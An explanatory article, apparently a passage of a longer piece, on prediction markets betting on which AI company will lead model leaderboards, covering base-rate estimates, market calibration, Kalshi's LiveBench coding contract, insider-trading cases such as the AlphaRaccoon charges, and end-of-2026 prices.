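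Because there were only two changes, the true chance of a new leading company in any month could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

A trader on 27 September had even less data. Up to August, the leader had changed once in 12 steps, which gives about an 8% chance for all of the leader's rivals combined. Polymarket's traders gave Google alone that chance, so by this standard their price was, if anything, too high.

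The rule can also be stretched over several months. Suppose the lead passes back and forth between two companies with probability q each month. The current leader is ahead after n months if the lead has changed hands an even number of times, which has probability:

½ × [1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ]

With q at one in seven, this gives 68% after three months and 57% after six. Traders were more confident in December 2025. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported a 74% price on Google leading at the end of March and 65% for the end of June, but Anthropic led both times. The comparison is unfair to the traders because the one in seven includes changes that hadn't happened by then. Both misses also came from a single event, Anthropic's move into first place in February.

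Google's 25-cent price just before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 is a fourth case in which traders gave the eventual winner less than an even chance weeks or months ahead. The rule failed in October too, and four prices are too few to show that the market is worse than the rule, especially since journalists are more likely to write about a surprise.

### Why one long shot proves little

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 8% happen about 8% of the time, events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Google's win is what should happen about once in every twelve or thirteen such contracts. If Polymarket had offered one 8% long shot in each of 14 months, and every price had been right, there would still have been a 69% chance of at least one of them winning:

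1 − 0.92¹⁴ ≈ 0.69

Google's win is weak evidence that the market was poorly calibrated. Suppose you were 90% sure that the market was well calibrated, and the only alternative was that events it prices at 8% happen 20% of the time. The win is two and a half times as likely under the alternative, so your confidence that the market was well calibrated would fall from 90% to 78%.

If events priced at 8% really happened 16% of the time, you would need about 110 independent contracts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one contract a month, that would take about nine years.

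Political markets had a similar upset in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning a primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Polymarket deleted a post boasting of her 96% chance. Kalshi's founders argued that one result doesn't invalidate a forecast. They have a financial interest in saying so, but they are right, because a candidate with a 95% chance of winning should lose one time in twenty.

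### Kalshi's contract on LiveBench coding scores

In August 2026, traders in Kalshi's LiveBench market disagreed sharply with a panel of forecasters about which company would have the highest coding average at the end of the year. That average combines scores for writing code and completing it.

Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* terms set the check for 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December and exclude later revisions. If companies tie, the $1 payout is divided equally among them and rounded down to a whole cent, so in a three-way tie each "Yes" on a tied company would pay 33 cents and each "No" 67. Kalshi's Arena contracts instead use tie-breakers to pick one winner.

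Anthropic's price barely moved between spring and late summer:

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| June | 62% | 31% | 6% |

These prices come from two versions of Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. 商傳媒 reported that Anthropic was still trading at nearly 60 cents in late August, while the eight-member panel's median forecast gave it 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%.

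Traders seem to have put more weight on Claude Fable 5's two-point lead, while the panel looked at what might come next. OpenAI already had four of the top six models, and seven of the eight panel members thought a version of GPT-5.6 made for its Codex coding tool was the release most likely to change the ranking.

If the panel was right, a "No" contract on Anthropic was worth 65 cents and cost about 40. A gap that large should attract buyers, unless they distrust the panel or don't want to tie up money for four months. The panel's members are unnamed, so traders couldn't check their record. The panel's approach was still better suited to a four-month question, because a two-point lead is easy to lose when both companies release models every few weeks. Both have released stronger models since, so neither forecast is much use for judging the contract now.

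### Trading on inside knowledge

A company's staff may know a model's launch date and its score from private testing before anyone else, which would give them the answers to the first three steps of the forecast.

Using the invented numbers from 27 September, someone who knew only that Argon would be released in time could replace the 35% with 100% and value the contract at 24 cents. Someone who also knew that Argon would debut in first place could value the contract at 68 cents. Either could have bought it for 8 cents. The low price three days before the listing suggests that few people with this knowledge had traded heavily by then.

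The largest documented case in related markets involves an anonymous Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. Gizmodo reported that the account made over $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the exact day on which Google launched Gemini 3.0. It later made about $1.15 million in less than 24 hours by betting on Google's list of the year's top searches.

On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he was AlphaRaccoon and used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million. The federal derivatives regulator sued him the same day, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026)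 describes the allegations as being about search data. A lucky or well-informed outsider could also have guessed the Gemini date. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't say which bets the employee made.

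In another case, insider trading is suspected but not proven. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, but the traders could have made the same profit by guessing well.

Kalshi's LiveBench contract bans trading on inside information, as its Arena contracts do, and also bars people who work for LiveBench. Kalshi has enforced this ban in other markets. The Associated Press (2026) reports that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos with almost perfect success, and that Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years. By June 2026 Kalshi also required traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they worked, and had set up a whistleblower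 channel, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

Polymarket's rules were vaguer. Dubach noted in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* in early 2026 that the platform's terms of service did not specifically mention insider trading, which could make a fraud case harder to bring. Dubach favours the columnist Matt Levine's view that insider trading is wrong because it is a kind of theft. On that view, an engineer who bets on a secret launch date misuses the employer's information, but a visitor to Arena who recognizes an unreleased Google model from its answers and bets on Google does nothing wrong.

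Insiders' purchases can make a price more accurate. But their profits come from other traders, who may stop trading if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer. If all the other traders left, the insiders would have nobody to trade with.

### Prices for the end of 2026

Polymarket's traders expected Anthropic to be in first place at the end of the year. On 27 September, Humphries had Anthropic at 75% and OpenAI at 9%, which left at most about 16% for Google and everyone else. Google had been at 12% in late July, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Orrery also showed prices of 50 cents for each of two unnamed placeholder companies, which can't have been real forecasts because they add up to a dollar without Anthropic.

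All of these prices date from before Argon. On 1 December, DeFi Rate showed no prices for the December markets. Its latest prices, from 24 November, were for the end of November and put Google at 97.25% and Anthropic at 1.45%.

If Google still led at the end of November, the simple rule gives it an 86% chance of leading on 31 December. The release-rate method gives a lower figure. Counting from 5 December, there is about a 60% chance that Anthropic adds another Opus or Fable model before the check. If such a model had a one in two chance of taking first place, Google's chance would be 70%, before accounting for OpenAI or Meta. But Claude Fable 5.2 was about 25 points behind Carbon in the default table on 22 November, so one in four may be a better guess, which would raise Google's chance to 85%.
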